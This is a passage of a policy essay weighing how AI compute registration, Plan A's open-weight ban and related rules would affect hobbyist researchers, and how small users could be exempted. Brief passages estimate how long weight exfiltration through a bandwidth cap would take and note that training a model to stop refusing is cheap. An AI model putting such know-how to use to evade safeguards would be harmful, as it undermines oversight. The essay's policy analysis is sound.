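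A registry of individual chips would cover slightly more. It would have recorded the H100s used in Jordan's contest, but the cloud company owned those, so a contestant would have encountered the rule only as an identity check when opening an account.

MIRI's draft agreement could have affected two more of the cases through its restrictions on research, which don't depend on a compute threshold. They would probably cover an optimiser that makes training cheaper, and might cover methods for extending a model's context on a small budget. Jordan could have been doing forbidden research even while staying far below 10^22 FLOP. So the talent argument applies to that agreement, but mostly to its article on research rather than the one on chips.

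Rules can also affect beginners by restricting the models they build on. Gerganov, kaiokendev and bloc97 all relied on LLaMA. Meta trained the smallest version with about 4 × 10^22 FLOP and the largest with about 5.5 × 10^23, which puts both in MIRI's monitored band. If an authority had refused those runs, or allowed them only if Meta kept the weights private, llama.cpp would have had no model to run, even though Gerganov himself would never have had to register. Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models would affect newcomers in the same way after 2030. For most of them, losing access to such models looks like a larger danger than having to register their own hardware.

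### The people nobody hears about

A list of famous cases can't show how many important researchers began as hobbyists, because it includes only cases chosen for their fame. Hobbyists who trained a model, got bored and went back to their jobs left no record. Suppose 50 well-known researchers started at home. If 5,000 people had tried, one in 100 became well known, and deterring a few hundred beginners would damage the field. If 5 million had tried, the rate would be one in 100,000, and deterring a few hundred would probably do little damage.

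The bias also works in the other direction, because the list omits people who gave up because they couldn't afford a GPU and contributors who never attached their real names to their work. We can't learn from the successes alone how often hobbyists succeed or how many the field has already lost.

Surveys don't fill the gap. The think tank MacroPolo has tracked the careers of leading AI researchers by sampling authors at NeurIPS, a large annual conference, but it records only degrees and employers, so it wouldn't show whether a researcher with a doctorate began as a childhood hobbyist. In a 2017 survey by GitHub, the main website for sharing code, about half of open-source contributors said that work was somewhat or very important in getting their current job. But the survey covered software in general, and its respondents were people who had stayed involved.

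Some important researchers certainly entered the field by unusual routes. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, has no university degree and first became known for blog posts explaining neural networks. But most people who write influential papers trained at universities, and nobody has measured what share of them depended on open work at the start, so the claim that many did is a guess.

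A better study would begin with everyone who joined a project, whether or not they succeeded. Researchers could start with EleutherAI's public chat server, comparing members who arrived in the same month and following them for five years. The study would still miss anyone who never joined.

### Deterring people above and below the line

The claim that registration deters people has a narrow and a broad version. In the narrow version, a rule deters people whose hardware or training runs exceed its threshold. In the broad version, it also deters people well below the threshold, because they misunderstand the rule, can't find a cloud provider willing to serve them, or come to see AI as something that requires official permission.

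The broad claim could matter more even if the effect it describes is tiny for each person. If there were 10,000 potential researchers above the line and a million below it, the field would lose 2,000 people if registration deterred 20% of the first group, and 10,000 if the system's existence deterred 1% of the second. These figures are invented, but they show why a critic shouldn't be satisfied by the reply that a threshold is too high to affect beginners.

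They also show how much depends on a percentage that nobody knows. Experience in other fields, such as drones and licensed trades, doesn't supply it. While Biden's reporting order was in force, from October 2023 to January 2025, the speed contests began, Jordan released Muon, and open-weight models multiplied. This is weak evidence against the idea that any reporting duty frightens beginners away, because the threshold was very high, the regular reporting system never started, and most hobbyists had probably never heard of the order.

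A stricter system would deter people in more ways. 1a3orn cites the review boards that approve university research as an example of misdirected safety effort, and US environmental law as an example of procedure that favours incumbents, since it has exemptions that speed up oil and gas projects but few similar ones for renewable projects. A registration office could develop the same problems. Its staff would design the forms around the companies that filed most often, and a volunteer group with no legal address would not fit the standard options.

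The effect also depends on whether people must register once or declare every run. Speed contestants may train the same small model dozens of times in a week. One identity check at the start would hardly bother them, but declaring every run would make the contest pointless. No serious proposal requires declarations for runs that small. For pseudonymous contributors, even a one-minute form would mean revealing their real names. kaiokendev might have registered readily or might never have started.

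### Money keeps out more people than forms

Supporters of registration can fairly reply that the cost of hardware already excludes far more people than a registration form would. One new H100 costs $40,000, more than many people earn in a year. Marketplace's *California explores possibility of public GPU infrastructure* (2025) describes EleutherAI itself as running on donated cloud services and grants. Hanna Hajishirzi, a professor at the University of Washington who works with the Allen Institute for AI, told Marketplace that access shouldn't be limited to a few non-profits and universities, because the community could solve many of the open questions together.

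Research on inventors suggests that this kind of exclusion is large. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues found that children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median income. They traced much of the gap to early exposure, since children who grew up around inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves.

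Given that result, a government that wanted more researchers would gain more by lending students GPUs than by not requiring registration. But if early exposure matters so much, a small obstacle at the start could do more harm than the time it takes would suggest. The high price of hardware doesn't justify adding another barrier, though it does reduce the number of people registration could deter, because those who can't afford a chip wouldn't be registering one anyway.

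Beginners can also start on small or existing open models, and many do. Mohammad Aflah Khan, a contributor profiled in EleutherAI's *community spotlight*, was working on another research project when he saw a post announcing the group's Pythia models. He visited its chat server and offered to help. Pythia includes models with fewer than 100 million parameters, small enough to study on a gaming graphics card.

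This reply is strongest in the short run. Nobody proposes to confiscate Pythia or LLaMA, and a student can learn how training works from a model that is years out of date. But a beginner who only sees old models will find it harder to contribute something new. Pythia also exists because EleutherAI could train it without asking permission. If groups like EleutherAI stopped training models, the ones available to beginners would gradually become outdated.

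### Would somebody else have done the work?

The cases differ greatly in how soon someone else would have found the same method. Researchers at Meta had independently developed kaiokendev's method of compressing positions, and they published it within days of his post, with a note acknowledging it. Without kaiokendev, the method would have appeared about a week later. Meta's paper didn't include bloc97's improvement, and it's unclear how long someone else would have taken to find it.

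A group in Switzerland led by Dan Cireșan and Jürgen Schmidhuber had already trained networks similar to AlexNet on GPUs and won image-recognition contests with them in 2011, so the same breakthrough would probably have come within a year or two without Krizhevsky. Meta released its open model OPT about 11 months after GPT-J, although the largest version was available only on request and the licence ruled out commercial use. Muon also had forerunners, including Shampoo, an optimiser Google researchers published in 2018, but six years passed before anyone turned those ideas into an optimiser that was so simple and needed so little compute.

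Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) studied replacement more directly in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, which examined fields of biology and medicine after a leading scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by about 8%. These newcomers made up for the lost papers and often brought ideas from outside the field.

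That gives some support to the idea that the field can replace a lost researcher. But a death leaves the way open to others, whereas a rule that deters beginners would also deter potential replacements. If registration put off one hobbyist in a hundred at random, the other 99 could probably do that person's work. If it mostly put off people with no institution behind them, the field would lose a type of contributor. Meta could replace kaiokendev on that occasion because it was looking at the same problem, but it had less reason to write llama.cpp, which helps people run models without a large company's servers.

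### Safety research in the open

The losses described so far are mostly losses of capability, and not everyone would regret them. Scher and colleagues want algorithms to stop improving, so in their view a rule that prevented Muon would have done some good. Anyone who hopes to persuade them with the talent argument has to show that registration would also prevent research that makes AI safer. 1a3orn made this argument in 2023, with an essay about extinction risk and a story about a blocked interpretability experiment.

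One example of such research by an outsider is the logit lens, a method published in August 2020 by a pseudonymous blogger called nostalgebraist. A language model normally turns its internal numbers into a prediction only after the last layer. The blogger applied that final step to the earlier layers of GPT-2 and found that the model's prediction of the next word often formed well before the last layer. Researchers at EleutherAI and elsewhere refined the technique in 2023 by training a small translator for each layer. The original work needed a downloaded model and very little computing power, so it would have fallen far below any compute threshold.

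Most open safety research examines a model that somebody else has trained, which takes much less computation than training one. EleutherAI's founders justified releasing model weights partly as a way to support this research, since a researcher who can use a model only through a company's website can't look inside it. But they withheld some findings that they thought were too dangerous to publish.

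The main danger to this work is again the loss of new open models. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) argues that Plan A would help outsiders. Companies would have to disclose their research, giving academics and independent researchers evidence that laboratories now keep private. That would be a large gain for anyone studying how companies train models and test them for safety. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, finds it misleading to call a plan more open because it forces companies to publish algorithms when it also bans new open weights.

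Krier has a point about interpretability. A researcher can learn from a published algorithm how to build a model, but she needs the weights to study its internals. Without them she would have to train her own model, and frontier models cost far more than an independent researcher could raise. The plan could give outside researchers access to the weights in secure data centres, but they would have to be vetted first, whereas nostalgebraist needed nobody's approval.

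In 1a3orn's story about emigrating researchers, scientists who stay in the United States keep doing safety research on low-powered machines, but nearly all of it turns out to be useless because the systems were too weak to resemble the dangerous ones. If that is realistic, it weakens both sides' arguments, since old open models are a poor substitute for new ones and hobbyists' safety research at home may be worth less than its supporters hope. The logit lens gives some reason for optimism, because researchers have applied it to models much larger than GPT-2. Other findings from small models may not transfer as well.

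### Weighing the loss against the safety gain

People can support registration even if they accept that it would keep a few good researchers out of the field. Zvi, who accepts most of Plan A's technical premises, thinks that everyone will probably die without major intervention, and that no light-touch solution he knows of would help much. On that view, losing a few researchers matters little by comparison, unless one of them would have solved the problem.

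How much safety the rule adds depends on what it restricts. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, another essay on Astral Codex Ten, argues that open models add only a limited risk of AI taking over, because the best closed models stay about six months ahead and the big companies don't know how to align their systems either, so hobbyists wouldn't be disrupting a situation that is under control. But when a commenter on 1a3orn's critique predicted that terrorists would misuse open models to engineer pandemics if Plan A dropped its ban on open weights, one of the plan's authors agreed that this would probably happen eventually, though better defences might prevent the worst.

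That exchange is about open weights. Merely requiring people to register chips would do little to stop a terrorist who downloads a finished model. Registering a student's second-hand GPU would add very little safety of any kind, and even a small chance of losing a future researcher might outweigh that benefit.

The talent argument is weakest against rules like Biden's order or the EU's notification duty, because few of the people it describes come anywhere near those thresholds. It is a serious objection to MIRI's agreement, but it is unlikely to persuade MIRI, which accepts much larger losses and wants to slow this research down. It should matter most to officials who want open research to continue and are deciding whether to set a threshold at, say, 10^22 FLOP, which would cover projects like GPT-J, or 10^24, which would not.

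### If AI does more of the research

The large laboratories report that their own models are doing a growing share of their research. If this continues, a beginner deterred by registration today may have arrived too late to make much difference anyway. A 16-year-old who buys a first GPU in 2026 might finish a doctorate in the mid-2030s, while Plan A forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody slows things down.

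Plan A's ten-year delay would change that. It would give human researchers more time to study AI systems and try out safety methods, and by 2040 someone who is 16 today could have been working as a researcher for about five years. Supporters of the delay therefore have more reason than most to worry about deterring newcomers. But the plan would also give young researchers more places to apply to, because it predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power, according to Astral Codex Ten.

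Some contributions take less than ten years to arrive. Companies were using bloc97's idea within months, and Kimi K2 came out about nine months after Muon's first record. Automated research might make such contributions less valuable, because a laboratory that can test thousands of optimisers overnight may find the next Muon on its own. Krier also cites Epoch AI's finding that better algorithms have mattered less relative to larger runs since about 2018, when computing budgets began growing faster.

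But AI can also help outsiders. If a good model can write the code and run the experiments, one person with a clever idea can do what used to take a team. Computing power would then limit that person more than skill or time, so a rule about computing power would matter more than it does now.

Checking the laboratories' work may be the job that automation changes least. When a company's model designs the next model and also writes the safety tests, outsiders have good reason to want an independent check. AI tools could help with much of that checking, but someone outside the company has to decide what to test and whether to believe the answer. Some of the people who can do this learned by taking apart open models in their spare time.

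## Ways to exempt or assist small participants

A government that wants a registry, but also wants hobbyists to keep studying how models work, can write the rules so that most of them never have to file anything, though every way of doing this gives up some oversight.

### Six ways to spare small users

The simplest exemption is to leave gaming cards, laptops and phones off the list of covered chips, as Sastry and colleagues recommend. Almost everyone who trains models at home would then have nothing to register. But the authority would be unable to track anyone buying gaming cards in bulk, a loophole that IAPS examined in its study of export controls. Exempting only small purchases of these cards would close much of that gap. A shop could sell four cards without a form but report an order for 500, much as American businesses report only large cash payments. The exemption would not help the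 owner of a second-hand H100 or people who rent data-centre chips by the hour.

For people who rent compute, it matters more who has to register. If the duty falls on chip makers and cloud companies, a student faces at most an identity check when opening an account. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that the largest data centres give auditors detailed but anonymised usage reports. In one method, the auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. If the answer comes back late, the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects customers' privacy. However, the auditor can't tell a secret training run from ordinary work without asking the provider. Providers may still turn small customers away to avoid checking them, unless the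 rule lets them skip the check below a stated number of chip-hours.

A university could register once for everyone who works there. American universities have a similar arrangement for radioactive materials. The university holds a broad licence, and its own safety committee decides which laboratories may use which materials. For chips, the university would report its total hardware and name a contact person once a year, and a doctoral student would deal only with the computing centre. The government would have to trust the university to notice a dangerous project.

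Volunteer groups that don't belong to an institution would need a host to benefit from registration by institution. Debian's host is Software in the Public Interest, a non-profit that holds money and property for free-software projects. A similar body could hold one registration for dozens of small AI projects.

The authority could also revise its thresholds on a schedule. Belfield writes that governments intend the 10^26 FLOP threshold to rise over time, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. He thinks a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, is possible by 2030. A law could tie the threshold to a fixed fraction of the largest known run, or raise it every year unless the regulator publishes a reason not to. Apple had to wait for officials to act in 1999, and automatic increases would spare small developers that wait.

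*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* lists sparing small companies, universities and individuals as one advantage of a training threshold. Raising the threshold regularly would preserve that advantage, but the authority would no longer receive reports on some models it once thought worth reporting. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced.

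Limiting access to the records can help protect people's names and addresses after they file. One way to do this is to leave the records with the sellers. American gun dealers keep their own sales records, and since 1986 federal law has barred officials from making rules that would gather them into a central registry. When police recover a gun, officials use its serial number to trace it from the manufacturer to the dealer who sold it. The same system could trace a smuggled H100 to its first buyer. But officials couldn't use it to see that one company had bought chips from forty dealers, so it would be little help in finding hidden clusters. A government that needs a central register could still require a court order before the police or tax authorities search it.

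The law could also expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This should appeal to people who expect a registry to expand, though expiry dates have a mixed record. Congress let the 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons lapse after ten years, but when 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire, it made 14 permanent. An expiry date protects people better if the authority must also delete its records, since an old list would make it easier to restart the registry. Supporters of a chain of custody can reasonably object that even a one-year gap would leave officials unable to say where that year's chips had gone.

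### A volunteer group with 32 H100s

Suppose a group of volunteers rents 32 H100s for 30 days to train an open language model. At $5.60 per chip-hour, this costs about $129,000. At 30% of peak speed, the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on roughly 590 billion tokens.

Under today's laws the group would almost certainly have nothing to report, since the run is a quarter of the EU's lowest indicator. A stricter country could use the thresholds from Scher and colleagues' agreement, 16 H100s for a cluster and 10^22 FLOP for a training run, but require only a declaration. Without relief, the group would then have to declare both the cluster and the run, and one volunteer would have to sign. Exempting consumer hardware wouldn't help, because H100s are data-centre chips. The table shows three designs that would help.

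| Design | Who files | What the group provides | What the authority learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on the cloud company | The cloud company | One member's identity and payment details | A named customer used 23,040 chip-hours |
| One registration per institution | A university or non-profit host, once a year | A description of the project, to the host | The host's total hardware and a contact person |
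| Thresholds that rise yearly with the frontier | The group in the first year, then nobody | Declarations of the cluster and the run, then nothing | One declared run, then nothing |

The third row uses Scharre's estimate that the largest runs double in size every seven months. After a year, the thresholds would rise to about 52 H100s and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, and the group would fall below both. If the authority instead divided the thresholds by three to allow for better algorithms, the training threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The hobbyist with four RTX 5090s could then cross it too, unless consumer hardware were exempt.

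Using a non-profit host could cost the group more than the paperwork would, because hosts commonly keep 5 to 10% of the money they handle, or $6,500 to $13,000 for this group. Putting the duty on the cloud company looks best for a group that trains one model a year, as long as one member is willing to give a real name. It also gives the authority a record of the training run, which a rising threshold would not.

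### Public computing as compensation

Governments can also offset the burden by giving small projects computing time. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) uses "public compute" to mean any programme that spends government money on access to computing. Some governments build their own machines, while others support networks of smaller sites or hand out vouchers for commercial cloud services.

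The best-known American programme is the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which is open to researchers, educators, students, non-profits and some small businesses. Its 26 corporate and non-profit partners include Microsoft and Nvidia, which donate cloud credits and other resources. In *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculated in August 2025 that NAIRR provided about 3.77 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 5,000 H100s, though at 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip the number is closer to 3,800. Even 5,000 would be about 0.03% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026, and could serve about 156 groups like the one above at a time if nobody else used them. California's SB 53 also provides for a public cluster, CalCompute, but Nagar and Eaves note that the bill only set up a commission to study it.

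Europe has spent more through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which shares supercomputers among European countries and has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers from universities, public bodies and industry can apply for free computing time, although companies must agree to publish their results. JUPITER, its largest machine, has about 24,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, each roughly comparable to an H100. EuroHPC also works with the EU's AI Factories programme, which planned 15 sites by 2026 and nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's AI capacity. Nagar and Eaves doubt that this will let Europe match the United States.

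Neither programme suits hobbyists well. Davies and Vipra found that most public compute serves established research communities. A voucher that a volunteer could spend with any cloud company would suit a small project better, though Davies and Vipra warn that vouchers may simply subsidise the dominant providers.

Applying for public compute is in practice a form of registration, and it is stricter in that the applicant can be refused. An applicant typically gives a name, an institution, a purpose and the amount of computing needed, then waits for officials or reviewers to decide. Someone like kaiokendev, who published under a pseudonym, would have to give up that anonymity to apply. A refused applicant can still rent chips elsewhere, but only if they can afford to, so a government shouldn't treat free computing time as a reason to set a low registration threshold. Davies and Vipra also recommend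 exploring conditions on users' access, and a government could make registration one of those conditions without imposing it on anyone who pays for their own computing.

### Plan A's exchange of open weights for open algorithms

Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030 but require companies to publish their algorithms, so small participants would lose access to new model weights but gain access to the algorithms.

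*AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement by the plan's authors, explains how publication would work. Companies would train models in special research data centres. The weights and much of the training data would go into a database that no human could read directly. A second database would hold the code, prompts and AI systems' written reasoning, and anyone could request material from it. A free public archive would keep a copy of any material that left the data centres.

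To stop the weights from leaking out with other data, the plan limits outgoing data to about 1 megabyte per second and auctions the bandwidth. This would only weakly protect a model with a trillion parameters. Stored at 8 bits each, the parameters take up 1 terabyte, which a thief who won all the bandwidth and went unnoticed could copy out in under 12 days. The limit would protect a model a hundred times larger much better, because copying it would take about three years.

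Members of the public could buy computing time inside these data centres and experiment on partly trained frontier models, with the same access as the companies' own researchers. According to the Planned Obsolescence post *Total research transparency would be nice*, the appeal is learning which work is frightening early enough to stop doing it.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* gives two reasons for opening the algorithms but not the weights. The first is that training code and data are better than weights for checking whether a model has a hidden agenda. The second is that weights are easier to abuse, because training a finished model to stop refusing requests takes far less computation than building a new one from published code. The second reason is stronger. A reader disputed the first, replying that weights would be more useful to an auditor for now because more of the existing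 methods for examining models need only the weights. One of the authors conceded that most of the training data would stay in the closed database, where outsiders could audit it only through AI systems.

The volunteer group with 32 H100s could learn a lot from a published frontier algorithm, but they couldn't train a frontier model with it, because a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take them about 1,700 years. They could apply the same methods to a small model, though it is unclear whether they could release it. Astral Codex Ten describes the ban as stopping big companies, which might mean it doesn't apply to volunteers. But if they had to train in a research data centre, their weights would presumably have to stay there.

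Time in a research data centre is also a poor substitute for running a model privately at home, because the public archive would record what researchers did there. The plan relies on competition among companies in several countries to keep any one government from controlling what people can ask. Alexander, who defends most of the plan, is less confident about this. He writes that foreign companies always comply when the United States tells them to block American users. Technically skilled users could get round a block, but he notes that only they could run open-weight models in the first place.

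As Alexander warned, the duty to publish is the more likely part of this exchange to disappear. The transparency supplement predicts that leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch will oppose it, and one co-author has written that the plan doesn't depend on it. The supplement's fallback is "filtered transparency", in which researchers would work inside secure sites and auditors would release partly redacted reports. Hobbyists would then get these reports in exchange for losing open weights.

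Other proposals would keep some weights open. In a published letter, Microsoft (2026) argues against prohibiting open weights, because people defending computers need models as capable as the attackers'. Microsoft concedes that nobody can control a model after its release. It also has a commercial interest, since it rents out machines that run such models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends selective openness with safeguards, instead of full openness or full closure.

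*Position* (2025) would require frontier laboratories to release a small open "analog" distilled from each large model. This might help a beginner with one gaming card more than anything in Plan A, because a small enough analog would run on that card. The proposal depends on safety findings from small models carrying over to large ones, and the paper cites some evidence that they do.

### Right-to-compute laws

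Some American legislators want to protect private computing by law. Montana's governor signed the Right to Compute Act on 16 April 2025, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The act's sponsor had earlier passed a law protecting Bitcoin miners. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which argues for such laws, calls Montana the first jurisdiction in the world to enact one. Lawmakers in New Hampshire and Ohio introduced their own measures in 2025. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has a version for other states to copy.

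The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases the right to compute on the state constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government restrictions on owning or lawfully using computers to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, meaning an interest of the highest order in protecting the public that the government can't achieve by less restrictive means. Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and it is the hardest one American courts apply to a law.

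A requirement only to declare a chip might not count as a restriction, since the owner can go on using it after sending the form. A court would be more likely to find a restriction in a ban on using unregistered machines, or in a rule that moved a university's servers to an inspected building. If it did, Montana would have to show that no milder rule would work. The state could hardly justify a register of its residents' home computers if reports from cloud companies would be enough. The act could therefore turn some of the exemptions above into legal requirements.

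The act mainly makes it harder for Montana itself to pass a law like New York's. It would not stop a national registry, because federal law overrides state law, and export controls, Biden's order and any treaty with China are federal matters.

### Free speech and searches

Critics of national rules have to rely on the federal Constitution. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the government may regulate what code does. Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because people can't read them. These cases matter more for Plan A's ban on new open weights than for a registry, which doesn't stop anyone from publishing.

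A better speech argument against registration is that it forces people to speak. American courts are fairly tolerant when the government requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells, but stricter when it asks for opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court ruled against parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A serial number or a FLOP total is a plain fact, so the argument is stronger against required risk assessments than against chip registration. Volunteers may have more protection than companies, because the tolerant standard grew out of cases about advertising.

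Volunteer groups could also cite *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California requirement that charities give the state's attorney general the names of their major donors. The Court objected that the state collected far more names than it used and could not reliably keep them confidential, since nearly 2,000 confidential donor lists had appeared on the attorney general's website. A registry that demanded every contributor's name would face the same objections, though probably not if it asked only for a single contact person.

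The Fourth Amendment limits inspections more than it limits record-keeping and reporting requirements. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that made banks keep records and report large cash transactions. The decision is a useful precedent for requiring cloud companies to report large customers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, but it left in place the duty to keep the registers.

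The U.S. Supreme Court allows warrants for routine housing inspections without evidence against the particular household. Even so, officials could more easily require a hobbyist to file a registration form than check whether it was accurate.

Plan A's response to Krier argues that the plan gives the government little power it doesn't already have. It says that a president can already take control of an AI company under the Defense Production Act or use export controls to stop it from releasing a model, and that publishing the evidence would let the public judge such decisions. A reader objected that using those powers does a government a lot of political damage and that it may lose in court. The objection is fair, because a standing inspection system would let officials do routinely what they now have to justify case by case.

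A simple registry is easier to defend than a rule making cloud companies keep detailed logs of each customer's work, since it needn't involve inspections or reveal what anyone computes. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that bank customers had no Fourth Amendment protection for records held by their bank. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it required the government to get a warrant for a week or more of mobile-phone location records, because they revealed so much about a person's life. A monthly total of chip-hours looks more like a bank record, but a log of everything someone asked an AI system would reveal at least as much as their phone's location.
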